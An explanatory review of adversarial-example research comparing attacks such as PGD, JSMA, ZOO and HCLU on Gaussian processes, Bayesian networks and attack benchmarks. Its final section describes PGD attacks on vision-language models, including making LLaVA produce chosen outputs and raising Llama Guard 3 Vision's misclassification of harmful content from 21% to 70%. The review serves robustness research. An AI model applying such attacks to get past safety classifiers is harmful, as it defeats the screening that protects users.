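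Grosse and colleagues tested such a check in their 2017 study, using Gaussian process classifiers for spam, malicious PDF files and two pairs of MNIST digits. They built versions of FGSM and JSMA that follow the gradient of the classifier's mean score. For an RBF kernel this gradient has an exact formula:

∂μ/∂x_i = Σ_n a_n · k(x, x_n) · (x_n,i − x_i) / ℓ²

Here x_n is the nth training input and a_n is its weight, the nth entry of K⁻¹y. Each training point adds a vector directed towards it, or away from it if the weight is negative. Training points much further away than the length scale ℓ add almost nothing.

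The gradient-sign version moves every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The saliency version repeatedly picks the feature with the largest derivative and changes it fully, until the prediction flips or it has changed as many features as allowed. Both versions ignore the variance. This is reasonable if the attacker only wants a wrong answer, because a higher variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but not past it.

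For the defence, Grosse and colleagues recorded the mean score and the variance on unaltered test inputs and calculated a 95% interval for each. They then rejected any input that fell outside. The table shows the percentage of inputs rejected, with the percentage that the classifier labelled correctly in brackets:

| Inputs | Spam | MNIST, 9 or 1 | MNIST, 3 or 8 | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.1 (92.7) | 8.9 (99.6) | 0.4 (94.4) | 11.0 (99.2) |
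| Saliency attack on the Gaussian process | 96.6 (39.0) | 29.8 (97.4) | 0.0 (72.9) | 0.0 (67.5) |
| Gradient-sign attack on the Gaussian process, ε = 0.3 | 100 (35.2) | 82.2 (51.0) | 0.0 (84.2) | 0.0 (95.4) |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on an ordinary neural network | 0.0 (71.6) | 0.2 (99.8) | 0.0 (54.4) | – |

On spam, the threshold worked well against attacks that made large changes but badly against those that made small ones. A gradient-sign step of ε = 0.01 lowered the spam filter's accuracy from 92.7% to below 70%, yet the threshold rejected only 3.6% of the altered messages, a lower rate than for unaltered messages.

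On the 3-or-8 task it rejected almost nothing. The average size of the mean score on unaltered images was about 10⁻⁸, compared with about 3.5 on spam and on the 9-or-1 task. The sign of the score still gave the right digit 94.4% of the time. But scores so close to zero suggest that the classifier already treated every test image as far from its training data, so an attack could hardly make the images look less familiar.

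On spam, the Carlini–Wagner examples reduced the average size of the score from 3.47 to 0.64, yet the threshold rejected none of them. This is probably because normal scores are positive for one class and negative for the other, so an interval that covers both classes also covers zero. A rule that rejected scores near zero might have caught many of these examples.

Grosse and colleagues offer a different explanation. The RBF kernel and the attack both use the L2 norm, so an attack that keeps the L2 change small also keeps the input similar to the training data. They leave open whether a kernel based on another norm would be vulnerable to attacks in that norm instead.

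The rejection rates count every altered input, including those the classifier still labelled correctly, so they don't show what share of successful attacks the threshold caught.

### Uncertainty in neural networks

Gaussian processes with simple kernels classify complex images poorly. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) therefore used a convolutional network to turn each image into features and a Gaussian process to classify the features, and trained the two together. On MNIST, FGSM raised this hybrid's error rate much more slowly than an ordinary network's.

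The hybrid made more mistakes on FGSM examples built against the ordinary network than on those built against itself, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Bradshaw and colleagues expected something like this, because the gradient of a Gaussian process may not lead towards another class. On the transferred examples, the hybrid was about as accurate as a deeper ordinary network. Its main advantage was that its class probabilities moved towards an even split as the changes grew, while the ordinary networks stayed more confident.

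Bradshaw and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on 1,000 MNIST images. It failed on the hybrid 381 times, and when it succeeded, the changes were on average 0.53 larger in L2 norm than for the ordinary network. Their pixels ranged from −1 to 1, so this is about 0.26 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. They read both results as signs of robustness. But this attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so a failure means the search missed a change that would have worked. The attack also normally uses logits, which the hybrid doesn't have, so they had to adapt it, which may have weakened it.

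Dropout can be used to estimate uncertainty with less computation. The defender runs the same network many times, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) used this method to look for adversarial examples made by FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. They separated uncertainty due to a lack of training data from uncertainty due to noise in the data, and also tried the ratio of the two.

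Uncertainty rose with the strength of an attack only in what they call the low-confidence window, where the change is starting to affect the prediction. Outside this window, a second measure worked better. It compares the features in the network's last hidden layer with those typical of the predicted class. With all the measures combined, the detector reached an area under the ROC curve of up to 99%, whichever attack made the examples. (This figure is the chance that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random unaltered one.)

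None of the five attacks is designed to avoid such a detector. An attacker who knows about the detector could add the uncertainty and the distance between features to the objective and average the gradient over many dropout runs, much as EOT does for other randomised models.

### Attacks that aim at the uncertainty

Unlike these attacks, HCLU is designed to keep the model's uncertainty low. Grosse and colleagues found that their HCLU examples lowered accuracy on three models other than the one they had attacked: a Gaussian process trained on different samples, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network.

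Grosse and colleagues then measured the Bayesian network's confidence and uncertainty as the mean and variance of its predictions across sampled weights. For comparison, they made Carlini–Wagner L2 examples on an ordinary network. On these, high confidence and low uncertainty occurred mostly with correct answers, as a defender would hope. On the HCLU examples, however, the network had high confidence and low uncertainty on many of its wrong answers, and low confidence on some images that it classified correctly. They concluded that such measures can't serve as a defence.

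The reversal shows that a Bayesian network can be wrong with low uncertainty, even when the attacker has never had access to it. It is less clear that HCLU's uncertainty constraint caused this, because the two attacks differed in other ways:

- HCLU demanded a confidence of 0.95, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used κ = 0.7. In a two-class network, a lead of 0.7 between the logits gives a confidence of only about 0.67. A fair match would need κ of about 2.94.
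- The HCLU examples came from a Gaussian process and the Carlini–Wagner examples from an ordinary network. A Bayesian network may simply have more in common with the Gaussian process.
- The Carlini–Wagner examples fooled the other models less often, leaving their accuracy between 50% and more than 90%.

A better control would be the examples that Grosse and colleagues made on the Gaussian process without the uncertainty constraint, but they did not include these in the transfer test. They also showed the uncertainties only as histograms, so readers cannot tell what share of HCLU examples a given threshold would have missed.

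Other attacks use a network's own uncertainty estimates. Tuna and colleagues describe their own family of iterative attacks, which use dropout uncertainty to choose each step. They also describe an attack by Liu and colleagues, which searches for a single change that works on many images. An uncertainty estimate computed from the network's activations guides the search. This attack requires a lot of computation because the estimate combines values from every unit in the network.

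### Comparisons on Gaussian processes

The length scale of a Gaussian process determines how steeply its score can change, so researchers can vary it to test whether a flatter model is safer. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021) trained pairs of classifiers to detect spam, malware and forged banknotes, and to tell two digits apart. Each pair had one short and one long length scale, such as 1 and 8 on MNIST, chosen to give similar accuracy.

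They expected the long length scale to be safer, because altering a flat score by a given amount should take a larger change to the input. It was safer against optimised attacks such as Carlini–Wagner L2, but less safe than the short length scale against one-step attacks with a large ε. A classifier with a long length scale stays confident far from its training data, so a large, crude change can still give it a confident wrong answer. With a short length scale, the same change takes the input into a region where the classifier can reject it. Rejecting inputs with a score of zero helped only the classifiers with short length scales.

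All of these attacks were crafted on other models, including neural networks, linear classifiers and a substitute Gaussian process, so that the examples would not favour either length scale. The results therefore show how well the attacks transfer, and a white-box attack on each classifier might give a different ranking.

The paper also argues that a Gaussian process can't be completely secure and still learn. A secure classifier would accept an input only if it lay within a fixed distance of a training point and every point within that distance truly belonged to the same class. For a Gaussian process to behave this way, no input can resemble two training points at once. The kernel matrix then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the model can't combine information from different training points and therefore can't generalise.

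As an example of overlapping training points, suppose that two B points, each with a training score of 1, lie two length scales apart. The point halfway between them has a similarity of 0.61 to each, so a rule that requires 0.7 would reject it as unsafe. But the two points together give it a mean score of 1.07, higher than at either training point, so the classifier labels it B at full strength. The argument proves that a classifier which generalises will label inputs outside the safe region, but those labels may still be correct.

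*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes* (Waegemans, 2021), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, describes FGSM, its iterative form, single-pixel attacks and HCLU but runs only FGSM. The thesis compares a Gaussian process with ordinary networks, which HCLU can't attack because they have no separate uncertainty to limit. FGSM also needed much less computation, since one gradient per image is enough to test every ε. This mattered because the Gaussian process was about 50 times slower than the largest network.

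This Gaussian process is the limit that a seven-layer convolutional network approaches as its number of channels grows. Waegemans trained it on 1,000 images of each MNIST digit. At ε = 0.1, it classified more than 80% of the altered test images correctly, while every ordinary network trained on the same images fell below 60%. Ordinary networks are fast enough to train on all of MNIST, and doing so narrowed the gap. Two of the three networks that Waegemans trained this way were more accurate than the Gaussian process at ε above 0.2.

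On the 3-or-8 task, gradient masking distorted the comparison. At ε = 0.4, two ordinary networks still classified 747 and 509 of the 1,984 test images correctly, while the Gaussian process classified only one correctly. But the gradient was zero for 714 and 417 images on those two networks, respectively, so FGSM left these images unchanged. An attack on the logits might have removed most of the networks' apparent advantage. The Gaussian process did better in the ten-class test, but only against FGSM, and PGD might have found changes that a single step missed.

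The toolbox notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy* runs PGD and HCLU on the same classifier but gives no success rates for either. The settings also rule out a fair comparison, because PGD could change each feature by at most 0.5, while HCLU could move anywhere between −1 and 2. The second HCLU run limits uncertainty, but it also narrows this range to between 0 and 2 and raises the required confidence from 0.75 to 0.95, so the plots can't show how much of the difference between the two HCLU runs comes from the uncertainty limit.

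### Why averaging might cancel the gradient

The theoretical case for resistance concerns directions in which the training data don't vary. Suppose a pixel c is black (0) in every training image and a network's margin includes the term w · c. The data then contain no information about w. Ordinary training typically leaves w at its random starting value, say 3, so an attacker can raise the margin by 0.9 by raising c to 0.3. A Bayesian network keeps every value of w that its prior allows, with positive and negative values equally likely. Each sampled network still has a gradient for c, but these gradients average to zero.

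*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) extends this idea to deep networks. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on the surface where the data lie, so any remaining gradient must point at right angles to that surface. For every such network that is infinitely wide, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. The paper presents the average gradient as provably zero. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) call that last step a conjecture, because the existence of opposite networks doesn't show that they are equally likely. They prove that the gradients cancel for Gaussian processes and, from there, for infinitely wide Bayesian networks.

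The proof assumes that all the data lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane in three dimensions. The formula for ∂μ/∂x_i given earlier shows why the proof works for an RBF kernel. The gradient is a sum of vectors from the input to the training points. When the input also lies in the plane, all of these vectors do too, so the gradient can't point out of the plane.

Leaving the plane doesn't help the attacker. If the input moves a distance h at right angles to the plane, every similarity shrinks by the same factor, exp(−h²/2ℓ²), and so does the mean score. The score moves closer to zero but never changes sign. At h = ℓ, the score falls to 61% of its original value, and a variance of 0.10 rises to 0.67. In this idealised case, the model resists the change because the sign stays the same, and detects it because the variance rises.

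The theorem doesn't apply to changes within the plane. If the two classes lie close together there, an attacker can move an input towards the other class, and the variance may fall as the input approaches other training points. HCLU searches for this kind of change.

Bortolussi and colleagues list several other limits. Real networks have finite width, and real data rarely lie in a flat subspace, although they expect approximate cancellation when the data are nearly flat around each input. The result applies to the average gradient, and the gradient's variance doesn't vanish. It assumes the exact distribution of the weights, not an approximation. It covers only attacks that use gradients, so an adversarial example may still exist near an input.

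Formal bounds for Gaussian processes don't have this last limit, because Blaas and colleagues' guarantee holds for every attack that stays inside the region their algorithm checks. But the algorithm checks a trained classifier around only one input at a time, whereas a whole class of models would be resistant if the cancellation argument held.

### Experiments on Bayesian neural networks

Bortolussi and colleagues tested Bayesian networks trained in two ways. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the exact distribution of the weights, but it is slow. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution and needs less computation. With both methods, the average gradient shrank as they sampled more networks, and it shrank faster with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

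A small average gradient doesn't stop FGSM or PGD, because both use only its sign. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The Bayesian networks were generally more robust than an ordinary network. PGD and Carlini–Wagner did little better than FGSM on them, which could mean that few adversarial examples existed or the stronger attacks were not working properly. PGD ran for only 15 steps with one restart. Each gradient was an average over 50 sampled networks, so noise could have obscured a small gradient.

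A larger test covered more than 1,000 Bayesian networks. Among those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate networks also tended to be more robust to FGSM, the reverse of the pattern in ordinary networks. Among those trained with variational inference, accuracy and robustness had a slight negative relationship on MNIST. The test measured how far FGSM moved the class probabilities, not how often the predictions changed.

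Bortolussi and colleagues added ZOO to check whether the robustness extended to attacks without access to the model's gradients, and it too was much less effective on the Bayesian networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ZOO can also fail when a model's outputs are flat or randomised. They also used different attack strengths for the different training methods, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

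Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, also found Bayesian networks significantly more robust, without any adversarial training. Making only the final classifier Bayesian, and leaving the feature-extraction layers unchanged, gave a sufficient improvement. But the attacks targeted an ordinary network, so the result shows only that those examples transfer poorly to a Bayesian one. An attacker who targets the Bayesian network itself could do better.

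Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, did attack Bayesian networks and reached the opposite conclusion. They used relatively simple attacks on three tasks:

- predicting the label from the average over sampled networks;
- detecting adversarial examples from the model's uncertainty;
- detecting semantic shift, meaning inputs whose content differs from the training data.

Feng and colleagues found that the Bayesian neural networks they tested were highly vulnerable, including those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which had looked safest in experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues. They also report conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed such networks were inherently robust.

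These attacks show that the theorem's protection doesn't reliably carry over to the networks people can train. They don't contradict the theorem itself, which applies to infinitely wide networks and data in a flat subspace. They are stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, in which the attacks may have failed only because they searched badly. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that suitably designed attacks easily fool detectors based on a Bayesian network's uncertainty. A defender can still use uncertainty to catch crude changes, such as large FGSM steps, but should test the detector against an attack that tries to keep uncertainty low.

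## Which attack is strongest when all have the same budget?

On the toy model, each of the four attacks comes out best by a different measure:

| Attack | Change to the input | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | (0.80, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| PGD, ε = 0.15 | (0.15, 0.15, −0.15) | 3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| ZOO, at its optimum | (0.171, 0.043, −0.086) | 3 | 0.196 | 0.171 | 0.50 |
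| HCLU, confidence constraint only | (0.732, 0.183, −0.366) | 3 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The strongest attack depends on how the budget is measured, so a success rate in one norm is a poor guide to an attack designed for another. If just one feature can change, only JSMA succeeds. With an L∞ budget of 0.15 only PGD succeeds, and with an L2 budget of 0.2 only ZOO does. HCLU fails all three tests because high confidence requires a larger change, but it is the only attack in the table that reaches 0.95 confidence.

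Some of these differences come from which version of the attack was used rather than how well it searches. For example, PGD also succeeds at the L2 budget of 0.2 when it takes L2 steps. A comparison of search methods should use the version of each attack that suits the norm, if one exists.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison requires the same norm, budget and goal. Papernot and colleagues counted a JSMA attack as successful only if the network chose a particular wrong digit, whereas any wrong class usually counts as a success for PGD. Comparing JSMA's 97% success rate with an untargeted rate would therefore understate JSMA's strength.

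The four attacks need different information about the model, so researchers can't give them equal access. An attacker with more information should do better, but it is still useful to know by how much. For example, the black-box ZOO attack nearly matched the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on small images.

Researchers often try to equalise computation by giving every attack the same number of steps, but a step takes much more computation in some attacks than in others. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On a ten-class problem, a JSMA round takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, one for each class. A ZOO round takes 256 forward passes. With a limit of 2,000 passes, PGD gets 1,000 steps, JSMA 181 rounds and ZOO only 7, in which it can update at most 896 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 features. A limit on passes therefore works well for comparing gradient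 attacks but practically rules ZOO out.

The remaining two conditions are tuning and implementation. A badly chosen step size or penalty weight can make a good attack look weak, and the same attack can score very differently in two libraries.

### How correct experiments can disagree

Two studies can correctly rank the same attacks in opposite orders if they use different budgets. Suppose attack A needs changes of 0.1 and 0.5 to fool a model on two images, while attack B needs 0.3 for each. At a budget of 0.2, A succeeds on one image and B on neither. At 0.4, A succeeds on one and B on both.

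*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ranking of two attacks can change with the distance allowed. It compares Kurakin's basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, with a version that adds momentum. On CIFAR-10, the momentum version did better at smaller L2 distances, but the two curves crossed near a success rate of 100%, and BIM was ahead beyond that point. The best settings for an attack can also change with the distance, so the ranking may depend on which settings a researcher chose. According to a survey in the same paper, JSMA and ZOO were both first presented with comparisons at a single point.

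To address this, Wu and colleagues divide a range of distances into equal parts, try several settings of each attack, and keep its best result in each part. They draw a curve through each attack's results and compare the areas under the curves. For attacks that use queries, they fix one of three quantities (distance, success or number of queries) and plot the other two. For example, they compare Bandits and Square Attack by fixing the L2 distance at about 3 and plotting success against the number of queries.

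The area still depends on the range. In the example above, A and B have equal areas between 0 and 0.5, but A is ahead if the range stops at 0.3. Keeping the best of several settings also favours the attack that the researcher tuned more thoroughly.

### What the large comparisons include

Four projects have each compared many attacks. DEEPSEC, a platform published in 2019, ran 16 attacks and 13 defences. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on eight models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They counted three attacks twice because they ran them both directly and through a substitute model. They plotted accuracy against the budget and against the number of steps or queries.

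In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split attacks into components and recombined them. In their scheme, an attack is a choice of loss, saliency map, norm and optimiser, plus two optional components: a random start and the Carlini–Wagner change of variables. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. PGD combines cross-entropy, L∞ steps and a random start, with no saliency map. JSMA combines its saliency map with L0 steps and has no loss. The researchers ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

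In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark recorded the best adversarial example found during each run, because many implementations return only the last one.

The table shows how much of the four-way comparison each project covers:

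| Comparison | JSMA | PGD | ZOO | HCLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dong and colleagues | No | BIM instead | L2 only | No |
| Sheatsley and colleagues | Modified, untargeted | Yes | No | No |
| AttackBench | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four projects includes HCLU, so its strength relative to the other attacks under a common budget is unknown. No project runs both ZOO and JSMA either.

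### Scoring an attack against the best of all

Nobody knows the smallest change that would fool the model for most images, so both of the newer projects substitute the combined results of all their attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues plot the lowest accuracy that any attack leaves at each budget. An attack's score is the area between its own accuracy curve and this lowest curve, so a smaller area is better. None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget.

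AttackBench sets a stricter standard by taking the smallest change that any attack found for each image. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, the best single attack leaves 50% accuracy, but the image-by-image combination leaves none. The score is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combination fools the model on every image. A and A* are the areas under the robust-accuracy curves of the attack and the combination, up to ε₀. A score of 1 means that the attack always found the smallest known change.

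Suppose that a model classifies two images correctly and the smallest known changes are 0.2 and 0.4. An attack that needs changes of 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the combination, and ε₀ is 0.4. Its score is (0.4 − 0.35)/(0.4 − 0.3), or 0.5. Making a change 50% larger than the smallest known change on one of the two images lowers the attack's score from 1 to 0.5.

Both standards depend on which attacks the researchers included. A stronger attack, if somebody invents one, would lower everyone else's score.

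### PGD under L∞ and other norms

PGD does well in AttackBench when the budget is measured in L∞. On CIFAR-10 it ranked fourth, behind the two versions of AutoPGD, which scored 97.6% and 97.5%, and BIM, which scored 94.6%. It finished ahead of an attack that scored 90.8% and well ahead of FGSM, which scored 62.9%. PGD normally works with a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues had to search for the smallest ε at which it succeeded on each image.

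Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 L∞ attacks on MNIST by the budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. PGD came 49th with a budget of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for BIM and 0.22 for the best attack. These differences are small, and the accuracy curves of the known L∞ attacks were almost identical at most budgets, so PGD's low rank doesn't mean it is a weak attack.

Dong and colleagues left out PGD on the grounds that BIM usually performs about the same, and the results also support this choice. Using BIM instead is reasonable for a single run, but BIM can't benefit from restarts because it always starts at the original image.

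PGD was much less competitive under other norms. Under L1, the sum of the absolute changes, the Foolbox library's version scored 55.6% on CIFAR-10, while the best attack scored 93.2%. A version for L0 scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, compared with 98.4% and 99.8% for σ-zero.

However, an attack doesn't always do best when its budget is measured in the same norm as its steps. Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks with L∞ steps beat attacks with L2 steps in 21 of 42 statistical tests where the budget was in L2. L∞ steps may have an advantage because they ignore the length of the gradient, so the attack keeps moving where the gradient is small. But L2 steps in their scheme also have a fixed length, which weakens this explanation. Given these results, a researcher should test several kinds of step even when only one norm matters.

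### JSMA and other sparse attacks

In tests by Sheatsley and colleagues, JSMA ranked about 30th of 192 L0 attacks on MNIST. It needed a normalised budget of 0.17 to reduce accuracy below 1%, while the best attack needed 0.10. Only about a third of the L0 attacks reduced accuracy that much.

They blame JSMA's saliency map. Replacing it with a rule based on DeepFool, or with no map at all, almost always improved the attack, which is consistent with the flaws Combey and colleagues had found in the formula. But unlike the original, the tested version had no target class, used the same map for raising and lowering features, and changed one feature at a time instead of two. The ranking is therefore stronger evidence about the saliency map than about Papernot and colleagues' targeted attack.

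Random starts, which often help PGD, hurt most L0 attacks. A random start changes nearly every feature and so uses up most of the L0 budget before the search begins.

JSMA also pays for its Jacobian. The cost of computing one grows with the number of features times the number of classes, and most comparisons ignore this. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore tried a budget that adds computing time to the size of the change:

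budget = size of the change + θ · time

The weight θ sets how much time counts relative to the change to the input. Time is ignored when θ = 0 and counts twice as much as the change when θ = 2. On MNIST, counting time changed the ranking of L0 attacks considerably but hardly changed the ranking of L∞ attacks. A slow L0 attack can therefore be the best choice for an attacker with plenty of time, but a poor choice for one who must alter inputs as they arrive.

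AttackBench tested six L0 implementations, but JSMA wasn't one of them, so the benchmark doesn't show where JSMA ranks among newer sparse attacks. It does show a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. VFGA, a sparse attack, used only 18 backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and scored 80.2%. On ImageNet, it failed on more than a third of the images even with no limit on the size of the change, while σ-zero always succeeded.

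### Queries compared with gradients

Dong and colleagues give the best evidence on how query attacks compare with gradient attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that five models still classified correctly with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | No defence | Adversarial training | JPEG compression | Random noise | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
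| None | – | 92.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 94.1 |
| FGSM | Weights | 21.6 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 |
| BIM | Weights | 0.0 | 48.3 | 3.2 | 23.5 | 12.2 |
| BIM | A substitute model | 70.3 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| NES | Scores | 0.0 | 65.5 | 2.1 | 79.7 | 12.1 |
| NATTACK | Scores | 0.0 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 2.4 |

NES estimates gradients, while NATTACK learns a normal distribution around the input so that most samples from that distribution are adversarial. Both could use up to 20,000 queries per image, while BIM took 20 steps.

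BIM and both query attacks fooled the undefended network every time, so their success rates on it don't show which is strongest. NATTACK matched BIM almost exactly on the adversarially trained network and beat it on JPEG compression and on the ensemble of three networks trained to make different mistakes. BIM must therefore have missed adversarial examples on those last two models, either because the gradients were misleading or because 20 steps were too few.

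The order reverses on the model that adds random noise inside the network. BIM cut accuracy to 23.5%, while NES barely reduced it. Noise makes NES's estimates unreliable, but the researchers had also adapted the white-box attacks to the random defences by averaging gradients. The gap of 56 percentage points reflects both BIM's better access to the model and this adaptation.

ZOO doesn't appear in this table because Dong and colleagues ran it only under L2 and plotted those results as curves. They also changed the attack to update one random feature at a time instead of 128. With the same limit of 20,000 queries, ZOO could make at most 10,000 such updates. That is about three per feature on CIFAR-10, but only enough to reach less than 4% of the features of an Inception v3 image, and the version of ZOO they describe doesn't use a smaller search space.

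The L2 budget on ImageNet was generous, which partly makes up for this. The L2 length of the change, divided by the square root of the number of features, could be up to the square root of 0.001. For Inception v3, that allows a length of about 16. Chen and colleagues had fooled the same kind of network with an average length of 1.20, although with many more queries. A test at this budget could show whether ZOO succeeds at all, but not whether it finds small changes, which is its purpose.

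### The best attack depends on the model

Adversarial training can overturn a ranking of attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues took the ten best attacks on their ordinary MNIST model under L2 and ran them on an adversarially trained one, where their median rank was 445th of 576. An attack chosen by testing on an undefended model may therefore be one of the worst against an adversarially trained model.

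The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset. Rankings on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST under L∞, but rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset in any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10 has far more features than the other datasets.

Each of 1,690 statistical tests compared two options for the same part of an attack, to find out which parts make an attack strong. Attacks that used the change of variables did worse in all 86 significant tests that involved it. Random starts did better in 51 of 83, and attacks without a saliency map did better in 131 of 187. These results favour PGD's design over JSMA's.

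Cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of paired comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, compared with about half on ordinary models. Croce and Hein, who invented DLR, had instead found it much better on average. Their collection included many defences that masked their gradients, and DLR protects an attack against saturated outputs. That protection is less useful against models given standard PGD training, which uses cross-entropy as its loss.

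The two projects also seem to disagree about optimisers. Sheatsley and colleagues found that Adam won half of the significant tests that involved it, plain gradient steps won a third, and AutoPGD's optimiser won only 16%. In AttackBench, however, AutoPGD was at or near the top in several norms, and few of the best attacks used Adam. Cinà and colleagues attribute success mainly to shrinking the steps during the run and making their length independent of the gradient's. Sheatsley's group tested hundreds of unusual combinations, while AttackBench covers attacks designed as a whole, so an optimiser can do well on average in the first study without being part of the best attack in the second.

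### When the software decides the ranking

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) points out that DEEPSEC, a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested defences with adversarial examples made on undefended models. This measures how well the examples transfer, so a defence can do well even if a direct attack would break it. In another version of the critique, Carlini reports that some attacks and defences in DEEPSEC performed only half as well as existing implementations.

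Another problem is that DEEPSEC averaged accuracy over attacks. A defence that fully withstood 15 of its 16 attacks and always failed against the other would have an average accuracy of 94%. An attacker would use the attack that works, so the defence's robust accuracy would be zero.

Dong and colleagues avoided such errors by using the original code and trained models for every defence, and by attacking the defended models directly. This solves the problem for defences, but results can also differ between versions of the same attack.

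AttackBench measured these differences:

| Attack and setting | Higher score | Lower score | Main difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | One random start or five |
| AutoPGD, ImageNet, L2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| AutoPGD, ImageNet, L∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

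All three gaps come from default settings. Five random starts would normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the 2,000 passes before the search could try smaller budgets, which led to the low score. An attacker with more time might prefer five starts.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes all four attacks, which makes it the obvious place to compare them, but its implementations rarely appeared among the best in AttackBench. Its version of BIM scored 22.6%, the lowest of all the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, although Foolbox's version ranked third under L2 on ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues did not test the toolbox's JSMA, ZOO or HCLU, so those may be better or worse. But someone who runs all four attacks from this library with default settings could easily end up ranking the settings rather than the attacks.

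Running times are also a weak basis for comparing attacks. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, Foolbox's BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282. The two methods are nearly identical and used almost the same number of passes, so most of the difference must come from the code.

Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors that made attacks crash or fail. In one library, DeepFool stopped working whenever a label equalled the number of classes. An error that stops the program is easier to notice than a wrong default, which lets the attack run but makes the model look more robust than it is.

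### PGD on vision-language models

Researchers now use PGD on models that answer questions about images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tests two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from a standard collection. The attacker has the weights and may change the image but not the question. JSMA, ZOO and HCLU are not part of the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

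| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

The paper concludes that Llama is more robust in relative terms, because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points while LLaVA's fell by up to 36. But Llama started with much lower accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, it lost 23% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for LLaVA, and LLaVA lost a greater share only at the two largest budgets. Llama's starting accuracy was also far below the 75.2% reported by Meta, its developer, probably because of how the researchers formatted the prompts or processed the images.

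The figures are more useful as a warning about the attack. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image at all, yet LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses based on the question, but an attacker with complete freedom should be able to find an image that misleads the model more often. Llama's accuracy also rose as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, which is another sign of a faulty attack. (The margin of error is 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain part of the rise.)

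The steps were large enough, since 30 steps of 0.063 can cross the whole pixel range. The problem may be the loss. Its formula includes the image and the question but no correct answer, so raising it may not push the model towards a wrong answer. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained a right answer anywhere in the text.

Other PGD attacks on such models have succeeded much more often. The same paper describes work by Bailey and colleagues, who used a PGD-based method to make a version of LLaVA produce chosen outputs, with success rates above 80%. It also cites Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content. PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. The low success rate on the 500 questions is therefore more likely due to a weak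 version of PGD than to robust models.

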